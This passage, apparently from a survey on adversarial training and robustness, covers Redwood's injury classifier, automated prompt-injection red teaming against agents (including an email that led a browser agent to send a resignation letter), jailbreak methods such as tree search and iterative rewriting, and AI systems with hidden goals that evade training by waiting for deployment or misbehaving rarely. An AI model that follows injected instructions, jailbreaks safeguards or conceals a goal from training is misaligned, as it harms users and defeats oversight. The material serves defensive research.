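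- **Automatic paraphrase.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the successful snippets. Redwood kept the versions that the classifier still accepted, and people labelled them again, since a paraphrase can lose the injury. This added 12,514 examples.
- **Tool-assisted rewriting.** Contractors started from an injurious snippet and tried to slip it past the classifier. The page highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible substitutes, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

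To measure failures on ordinary inputs, contractors labelled 100,033 fresh snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The original classifier and the one trained on all three attacks each missed two of the injurious snippets. Both used very strict thresholds, rejecting anything with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2%. The filter therefore rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. Redwood estimated that the filter, before any adversarial training, reduced injuries from about 2.4% of sentences to 0.003%, so most of the reliability came from the threshold. A task with few good answers, such as playing a winning move in Go, would leave less room for a strict threshold.

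Redwood also measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find a failure:

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rewriting tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The final classifier caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that training had repaired some old weaknesses without adding many new ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder, though this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier. The worst of the ten that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand. In the worst of the ten that fooled the final classifier, a woman who had just died saw her father smile at her, which implied that he was dead too.

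When Redwood announced these results, one reader objected that the effort needed to find a failure had only about doubled. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and suspected that the first doubling is much easier to achieve than later ones. This is a fair reading of the table. Ten doublings from 13 minutes would bring the time to about nine days of continuous work, and twenty to 26 years. Ziegler's team replied that the classifier was still harder to fool than most machine-learning models, and that a few thousand examples are not many for a model of that size.

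Redwood later wrote that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples or removed blatant failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury.

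Redwood's team had several explanations. The classifier had hardly learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it called more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites safe, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. The instructions rewarded contractors for low scores, so they wrote borderline cases, and training on hints of an injury did little to prevent explicit injuries. Many contractors also reused a few simple tricks. They had little reason to look for new ones because Redwood updated the classifier only once during the last attack.

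The task was also a poor model of the failures that Christiano most wanted to prevent. A classifier that overlooks an injury has usually misunderstood the story. This is a benign failure, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes. Redwood concluded that a better test would use catastrophes that a system can cause only by acting competently. The experiment is good evidence that a modest version of the loop falls well short, but it doesn't show how well a more thorough version would do.

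### Rarer, or only harder to find

In the Redwood experiment, failures took twice as long to find after adversarial training, but there was no sign that they had become rarer in ordinary use.

The random test was too small to reliably detect even a tenfold improvement. Two misses among 2,447 injurious snippets are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled examples and cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. Deliberate search accounts for most of that difference, since contractors without the tool took only seven minutes longer to find a failure.

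Time to failure is easier to measure, but it depends on who is searching and how. Suppose half of a system's failures in use come from situations its red team knows how to construct, and half from situations that would never occur to the team. After training removes the first half, the team will find nothing, however long it looks, but the system will still fail half as often as before. If the team's attacks never resemble real inputs, training on them can lengthen the search without changing the failure rate in use. Redwood suspected something similar, that its classifier had learned to recognise the style of tool-made snippets and to treat only those snippets more cautiously.

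Neither measure can replace the other. Ziegler told AXRP that they correspond loosely to two ways a system with a hidden, unintended goal could get through training. It could wait for some striking change that shows it has been deployed, and an adversary might discover this by producing such a change. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it, in which case only the failure rate matters.

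Newer methods estimate very small failure rates without waiting for failures to appear by chance. In one method, importance sampling, researchers draw replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The main danger, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), is that the altered model may hardly ever produce some kind of failure that the original does produce. The corrections then become huge and the estimate unreliable. An adversary that overlooks a kind of failure causes much the same problem.

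Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They use the model's internal activity to identify partly written replies that seem to be heading for the rare event, and periodically shift effort towards them. In their safety-related tests, this was more efficient than plain random sampling. Researchers could use such methods to check whether adversarial training has made failures rarer on a given set of prompts, though the result may not hold after a distributional shift.

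### Automated red teams in the training loop

Redwood tried to train a language model as the adversary and did not succeed. One obstacle to automating the attacks was that a person had to decide whether a reworded snippet still contained an injury. More recent projects have made faster progress on failures that programs or other models can detect. A common one is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping an AI agent will follow them. A program can often check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending a password to an outside address.

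OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this loop in a product, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker could try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before submitting it. One attack was an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all users. It expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully "solved".

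*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger effort that followed. The team trained an attacker against several defending models at once, using about as much computation as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of a flagship model. The procedure closely resembles Christiano's game. Each round starts with a task, such as searching the web, a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, and a harmful goal. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks reject attacks that no realistic outsider could carry out. The attacker earns a reward if its final version works, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. The defender has to complete the task because an agent that refused everything would be safe but useless.

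The researchers then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a model for public use. One of these attacks imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that this attack worked more than 95% of the time on the earlier GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation, succeeded in 0.05% of attempts. OpenAI found no loss of general ability.

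This is far better than a doubling, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, 2,000 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. The success rate also varies with the test. When GPT-Red attacked through planted content and could query GPT-5.6 repeatedly, it succeeded in somewhat under 4% of attempts.

These figures raise the same doubt as Redwood's, because GPT-Red supplied the attacks for training and most of those for testing. GPT-5.6 may partly have learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular. It resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 contest, but they could not adapt those attacks to the new model. It also resisted more than half of the attacks in each of several harder sets that the researchers had kept out of training.

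An attacker with varied tactics reduces this danger but is hard to train. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that training attacker and defender together can be effective but tends to make the attacks more alike, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem with a single defender. Training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses helped, because no single trick worked on all of them. They also found that an attacker that kept learning produced more robust defenders than one that stayed fixed, which supports Redwood's view that it had updated its classifier too rarely.

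An attacker may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) therefore trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender, using the majority vote of several experts as the correct verdict.

Automation has made very large searches possible. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU hours, about 80 years on a single chip, to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. If each GPU searched at the speed in Christiano's illustration, this would be enough time to reach the 30th kind of failure, compared with the 23rd after one year on a single GPU.

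People still tell these adversaries what to look for. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, loosened this restriction somewhat by training a small model to attack other models in pursuit of any goal described in plain language. The model improved even at goals absent from its training, but someone still has to think of the goal. GPT-Red's developers likewise supplied its harmful goals, and they also built the environments and chose where in them it could plant an attack.

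## Choosing training environments adversarially

An adversary can also choose the training environment, such as the layout of a maze or the location of a reward. This can help prevent goal misgeneralisation. In the standard example of this failure, a game agent ran past a coin that had been moved.

### An agent that runs to the right

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so developers can have as many as they want.

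*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained agents with a coin in its usual place, then changed only the coin's position, moving it to random places the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

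An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The whole difference could be due to the agent avoiding hazards better.

Agents went for the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. But in a similar experiment with cheese in the corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

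In each case the researchers already knew which feature to vary. Developers of a more complicated system may not know, and they need a way to find the informative levels and train on enough of them.

### Why rare levels have so little effect

Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the far right in 0.1% of training levels. Getting the coin earns 1, and running right earns nothing in those levels. An agent that always runs right averages 0.999, while one that always gets the coin averages 1. Small differences in skill can outweigh that gap. An agent that went for the coin everywhere but died in 0.2% of levels would average 0.998, less than an agent that always ran right and never died, even though the second agent has the wrong goal.

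Reinforcement learning therefore has very little to work with. If the agent goes for the coin with probability p in the unusual levels and always succeeds in the others, its average return is

1 − 0.001(1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.0001. With 256 levels in a batch, about 77% of batches contain no unusual level.

An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. The agent that runs right has a regret of 1 in the unusual levels, and the agent that gets the coin has a regret of 0 everywhere. Their worst-case regrets are therefore 1 and 0, although their average regrets are almost equal.

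An adversary that searches for high regret will pick the unusual levels for as long as the agent runs right. If it raises their share to one half, running right earns only 0.5 on average, and raising p from 0 to 0.1 now adds 0.05, 500 times as much as before. The search requires no information about coins, only evidence that the agent could have earned more. Once the agent has learned to get the coin, its regret in these levels falls to 0 and the adversary picks levels that expose other weaknesses.

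### Three ways to choose a level

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe the general problem. Developers supply an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm fills them in to produce training levels. Let θ be one such level and π the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. V(π; θ) is the policy's expected return in that level, the total reward it can expect, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The regret of the policy is

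G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum runs over all possible policies π′.

The simplest approach is domain randomisation, which draws θ from a fixed distribution regardless of how the agent is doing. It is easy to run, but the agent seldom sees levels that are rare under that distribution. For example, blocks scattered at random over a grid hardly ever form a maze, so the agent gets little practice with mazes.

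A return-minimising adversary instead picks the level with the lowest V(π; θ). This is close to the min-max objective for images, with levels in place of pixel changes. But a level may be unsolvable, whereas an altered photograph of a horse still has a correct label. If the adversary can place walls, it can seal off the coin, so the agent gets no reward whatever it does and learns nothing.

A regret-maximising adversary picks the level with the highest G(π; θ), which excludes such levels. For an agent that always runs right, the choices look like this:

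| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the far right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin elsewhere, within reach | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin sealed off by walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the agent starts to get the reachable coins, the levels with sealed-off coins have the lowest return, so an adversary that minimises return will settle on them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) reports this in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. With a return-minimising adversary, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the stored training levels in most settings, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

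Training against a regret-maximising adversary aims at the policy with the lowest worst-case regret:

min_π max_θ G(π; θ)

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 for decisions under uncertainty. Dennis and colleagues consider the case where outcomes divide into successes and failures, with a larger gap between the two groups than within either. They prove that if some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible, the rule selects a policy that does so too. Choosing levels at random, or to minimise the policy's return, doesn't guarantee this.

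### PAIRED, step by step

Regret is hard to calculate because it depends on the best possible return, which developers seldom know. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to use, the antagonist is another agent that plays the same levels, and the environment designer is the adversary that builds them. Each round has four steps:

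1. The designer builds a level. In a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times.
3. The computer estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives minus that amount.

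The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's return, so it can reduce the regret only by increasing its own. The designer gains nothing from a sealed maze, where both agents get a return of 0, and little from a maze that both solve equally well.

This arrangement also tends to raise the difficulty gradually. Suppose the agents earn more for reaching the goal sooner, and the protagonist fails in two mazes where the antagonist earns 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other. The designer gets more reward for the first maze, which is easier. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the designer has to build harder mazes to keep earning a reward.

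Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist reaches the lowest worst-case regret if training arrives at an equilibrium where the protagonist cannot improve against the other two networks, and the designer and antagonist cannot improve against the protagonist even by changing together. Training several networks against one another may never reach such an equilibrium, so the theorem supports trying the method but does not guarantee the result in any particular run.

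In the PAIRED experiments, agents trained in generated mazes were tested on harder mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another large maze in 18%. Agents trained with a return-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and those trained with domain randomisation solved neither. In a second experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the return-minimising adversary could push at full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED kept the task feasible without anyone tuning the limits on the adversary's strength.

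These experiments tested agents' skill, but did not test whether the method also prevents agents from learning the wrong goal. A PAIRED agent that fails in a labyrinth has probably got lost, which is a benign failure.

### Regret and the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. In most training levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing levels, which are rare in training but common in deployment, are those where some policy that is best for the proxy falls well short on the true goal.

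Their first theorem shows how ordinary training can go wrong. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If distinguishing levels make up no more than ε of the training distribution, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. Pursuing the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so the average falls short by at most ε. In the coin example, training that comes within 0.001 of the best average could stop at an agent that runs right, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

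The second theorem concerns regret. If a policy observes the whole level and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. Such a policy could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in each level, and so at most ε on average over any mix. If the policy observes only part of the level, the bound is looser to allow for mistakes no policy could avoid.

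The guarantee is strong because it assumes a return within 0.001 of the best possible in every level. That is much harder to achieve than getting within 0.001 on average, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing it.

The researchers tested practical versions of the two approaches in three mazes. In the first, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that had learned to value keys for their own sake would waste time collecting keys it didn't need.

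The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Domain randomisation and the regret-based methods both drew levels from this mix, but the regret-based methods also kept a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. One of them, ACCEL, also made copies of the stored levels with small random changes, so it could quickly produce many variants of one informative level.

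With domain randomisation, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and the key maze unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods produced the right behaviour in the corner maze at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most effective method, and was robust in all three mazes at every share tested above zero. A separate program calculated the exact regret by solving each maze.

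Even with 1.5 billion training steps, domain randomisation did worse at low shares in the dish maze than most regret-based methods did with 200 million. Regret-based training is slower per training step, though, because the agent also has to play levels to estimate its regret. In the two cheese mazes, each run took about twice as long for the same number of training steps.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

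Regret could be computed exactly only because the mazes were small enough for a program to solve. The practical estimate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it has ever achieved there. In the key maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in that maze's distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance and the highest return on record is too low. ACCEL then apparently filled its store with the wrong levels.

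PAIRED can fail in a similar way. If the antagonist also learns to run right, both agents earn nothing when the coin is elsewhere, so the estimated regret is 0, the same as for a level where walls seal off the coin. The antagonist is rewarded for reaching the coin, but it has to reach it at least occasionally to learn from that reward.

Some other estimates use the critic, the part of the learning system that predicts future reward, but the critic can misgeneralise too. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a CoinRun test in which the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. In 114 trials, the agent ran through the wall every time it got there, even though its critic assigned the highest value to standing at the wall. The presence of the coin made no clear difference to the critic's predictions. A critic like this gives a poor estimate of the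 reward the agent could have earned by going for the coin.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, a problem that worsens in larger environments. They propose a new estimate and a designer that receives more frequent rewards as it builds a level. Together these consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

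*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability rather than regret, favouring those that the agent sometimes solves but has not mastered. This is sensible for teaching skills but could work badly for correcting a goal. If an agent always runs right and never gets the relocated coin, the levels where the coin has moved would have zero learnability, even though the agent's regret on them is as high as possible.

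The timing of the informative levels may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then retrained most of them to reach another. They then tested which of two objects in a maze the agents preferred. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. This suggests that an adversary should start early, before a proxy is well established. The evidence is indirect, because the second stage changed the goal itself rather than adding levels that separated the goal from a proxy.

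### Environments written by language models

An adversary that designs mazes chooses from a short list of features. If the adversary is a language model, it can write a new environment as a program, which gives it many more options but makes it harder to check that a task is possible.

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5.2 to write both environments and the programs that act in them. At each step, the model proposes several changes to the current environment, and the system keeps the version in which the existing programs succeed least often. Because this adversary minimises return, it would favour impossible mazes, so the researchers needed hand-written checks to exclude them. They suggest using regret instead in future work.

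*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to regret. It had nine language models write interactive tasks for one another, each with a private hint. The goal was to write tasks that capable models would fail without the hint and pass with it. Success with the hint corresponds to the antagonist's return, since it indicates that the task is feasible. Each model revised its tasks once after seeing how other models had played. The pass rate without hints fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, and the average benefit of a hint rose from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points.

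The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, on larger sets of tasks from four authors. They compared its average gain on five other benchmarks with how much each author's hints had helped it before training:

| Author of the training tasks | Benefit of hints before training (points) | Average gain after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B itself | 10.0 | 1.3 |
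| Inkling-Small | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.0 | 0.1 |

The order fits the idea that a regret-like gap identifies useful training tasks, though four authors and one learner are little evidence. The gap also doesn't guarantee that a task is valid. For three of the 360 task instances, no model succeeded without a hint, but between four and eight of the nine models succeeded with one. Two AI auditors and a manual review found all three invalid. According to Jin and colleagues, another system, SPADE, trains its designer directly on the difference between returns with and without hints.

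Language models can also simulate an environment's responses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that imitates seven kinds of environment, including web browsing and software engineering. Developers can add targeted disturbances that real environments rarely produce. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained only in real environments.

All of this work measures how well agents complete tasks, so we learn little from it about agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. *SIGMA* (2026) is more relevant to goals. A language model first writes short contrasts between aligned and misaligned behaviour, such as reporting a failed test versus hiding it. It then invents situations where that choice arises, and a separate call to the same model screens them. These situations are starting points for training tasks. They resemble distinguishing levels, but the method starts from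 a list of possible failures instead of searching for high regret.

### What the designer and the reward have to get right

Choosing environments adversarially can correct an agent that has learned a proxy goal only if the designer can generate an environment that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal. In CoinRun, a designer that could move the obstacles but not the coin would never expose an agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, it may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations.

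The maze experiments show the same limit. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels and ACCEL's random changes could not create any, ACCEL did not prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let those changes move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. Reweighting existing data, as *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) does with a language model's data sources, would not have been enough. "Regret" in that title has a different sense, which is how far the training process falls short of an ideal solution over time.

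The reward must also be right in the distinguishing environment. Suppose CoinRun had rewarded the agent for touching the wall at the end, because the coin always lay beside it. This would make no difference in ordinary levels, but when the coin is elsewhere, running right would earn 1 and going only for the coin would earn 0. An agent with the intended goal would then have a regret of 1, and the adversary would oversample the levels that train the agent out of that goal.

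In a small game, developers can avoid this mistake by writing the reward in terms of the coin. Avoiding it is harder when a language-model agent faces an unfamiliar situation and a program or another model has to judge whether the agent did what people wanted. Even if the reward is correct, the agent may value the reward itself rather than the intended result, and varied training may make this more likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases. They suggest that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in those cases and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour anyway.

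## Whether robustness extends to conditions not used in training

Adversarial training directly corrects only the failures that its adversary finds, but it can also teach the system to avoid some others. Image classifiers trained on attacked photographs become more robust on photographs they have never seen. They also become more robust to attack programs not used in training, as long as no pixel changes by more than the limit used in training.

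To test whether robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training, researchers use held-out attacks, which they exclude from training, and adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the finished system. Adaptive attacks are usually the harder test because the attacker can search for weaknesses that remain after training.

### Other changes to images

An attacker outside the laboratory can do more than adjust pixels slightly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* mentions rotating a picture, adding a patch to it, and searching real photographs for ones the classifier gets wrong.

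Robustness to one kind of change can even reduce robustness to another. The two invented linear classifiers described earlier both gave an image a score of 3, but only the one with 40 weights of size 0.5 withstood small changes to every pixel. The other had 784 weights of size 0.1. If the adversary may instead change only ten pixels, but each by 0.8, the 784-weight classifier loses 10 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8 points and stays correct, while the 40-weight classifier loses 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 points and fails. In 2019 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that there are such trade-offs between different limits on pixel changes, and between pixel changes and spatial ones such as rotation.

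Unlike attacks, natural shifts such as new weather or a new source of photographs are not chosen to fool the classifier. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training helped classifiers handle distortions that vary sharply from one pixel to the next, such as random noise, but made them worse at handling distortions that change large areas smoothly, such as fog. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail probably depends more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs.

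Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections of images helped most.

These findings are older and mostly concern smaller networks. Robustness within the usual pixel limits has improved a lot since then. In early 2023 a leading defence kept 43% accuracy on ImageNet when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, while the classifier that Wang, Li and colleagues trained in 2024 kept 71.0%. But that figure doesn't measure how well the newer classifier performs in fog. The classifier also trained on billions of images from the web, so if it does well in unfamiliar conditions, the varied data may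 contribute more than the adversarial training. The disagreements between robust classifiers and people described earlier are some reason to doubt that robust classifiers handle unfamiliar images well in general.

### How an attacker beat KataGo

KataGo lost almost every game to the specially trained opponent described earlier, even though robustness should be easier to achieve in Go. The best programs play far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well already requires coping with an opponent who is trying to win.

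Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained that opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. Their adversary repeatedly played fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions, and learned only from its own moves.

The first weakness the adversary found was that KataGo, when playing without looking ahead, could be induced to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training used. After the researchers added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

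Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different adversary. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before a move, and about 64 visits are enough to make it superhuman. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where each move takes over an hour on good home hardware.

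The adversary is generally bad at Go and loses to amateurs. People can also copy its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

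### Old and new attackers against the defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits using a slightly different version of the attack.

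Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after it had run for longer, along with two others:

- **Hand-written positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding positions, including new ones that online players had discovered, until these made up a few tenths of a percent of its practice games.
- **Repeated rounds.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
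- **A different network.** KataGo's network looks for local patterns and combines them, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table shows the computation used to train each new adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a fraction of the computation used to train the defended program.

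| Defended program | Wins by earlier attackers | Wins by a new attacker | Visits against new attacker | Cost of new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| Same program, different attacker | 0% | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | not given | 56% | 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | a few percent | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
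| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | a few percent | 81% | 512 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The last figure is high because the transformer program had received little training and the total includes the original adversary's training. The attacker needed less extra training than the program it beat had received.

Every defence worked well against existing attackers but failed against a new one. Most of the new attackers still used a ring, varying its size and position or the shape of the small group inside it. A person can defend against these variations in much the same way each time, by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. Rings seldom arise when KataGo plays itself, so its training includes few of them, and training against each adversary covers only a few of the many ways such a fight can go.

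The attacker that won 91% of games used a new strategy, inducing KataGo to give away two stones in order to recapture one, when the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and giving up the stones would not have helped it even if the recapture had been legal. More search by KataGo reduced this attacker's success faster than that of the ring attacks.

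The nine-round defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The version the researchers started from won 66% of its games against the defended version.

A later paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a small Go network that alternated ordinary layers with transformer layers. In 720 games from 24 openings that each contained a ring, the original adversary's success rate was 23.91% against this network, down from 70.44% against a comparable ordinary one. But nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested had lost only 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, but it lost far more to a new one.

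According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo's developers have released a stronger transformer network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This should help in ordinary games, but the experience with the earlier transformer is a reason to wait for tests against a newly trained attacker before judging the new network's robustness.

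### Language models under familiar and adaptive attack

Attacks on language models resemble ordinary requests and take many forms. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, so an average success rate can hide what training has fixed. They also find far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, partly because an attacker needs only one method that works.

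OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, described earlier, give only a rough comparison between familiar and held-out attacks, because the held-out sets were also harder.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared adaptive and fixed attacks on three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. He started with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and used another language model to disguise them. The adaptive attacks were tree search, in which the attacking model tries several versions of a request and develops the promising ones, and iterative rewriting, in which it revises a request after each refusal. The fixed attacks were one-shot persuasion, which places the request in a sympathetic context, and static obfuscation, which applies a set disguise such as an encoding or a role-play template.

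Five models from different developers then evaluated the replies that an automatic scorer had flagged. Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of the five labeled the reply harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
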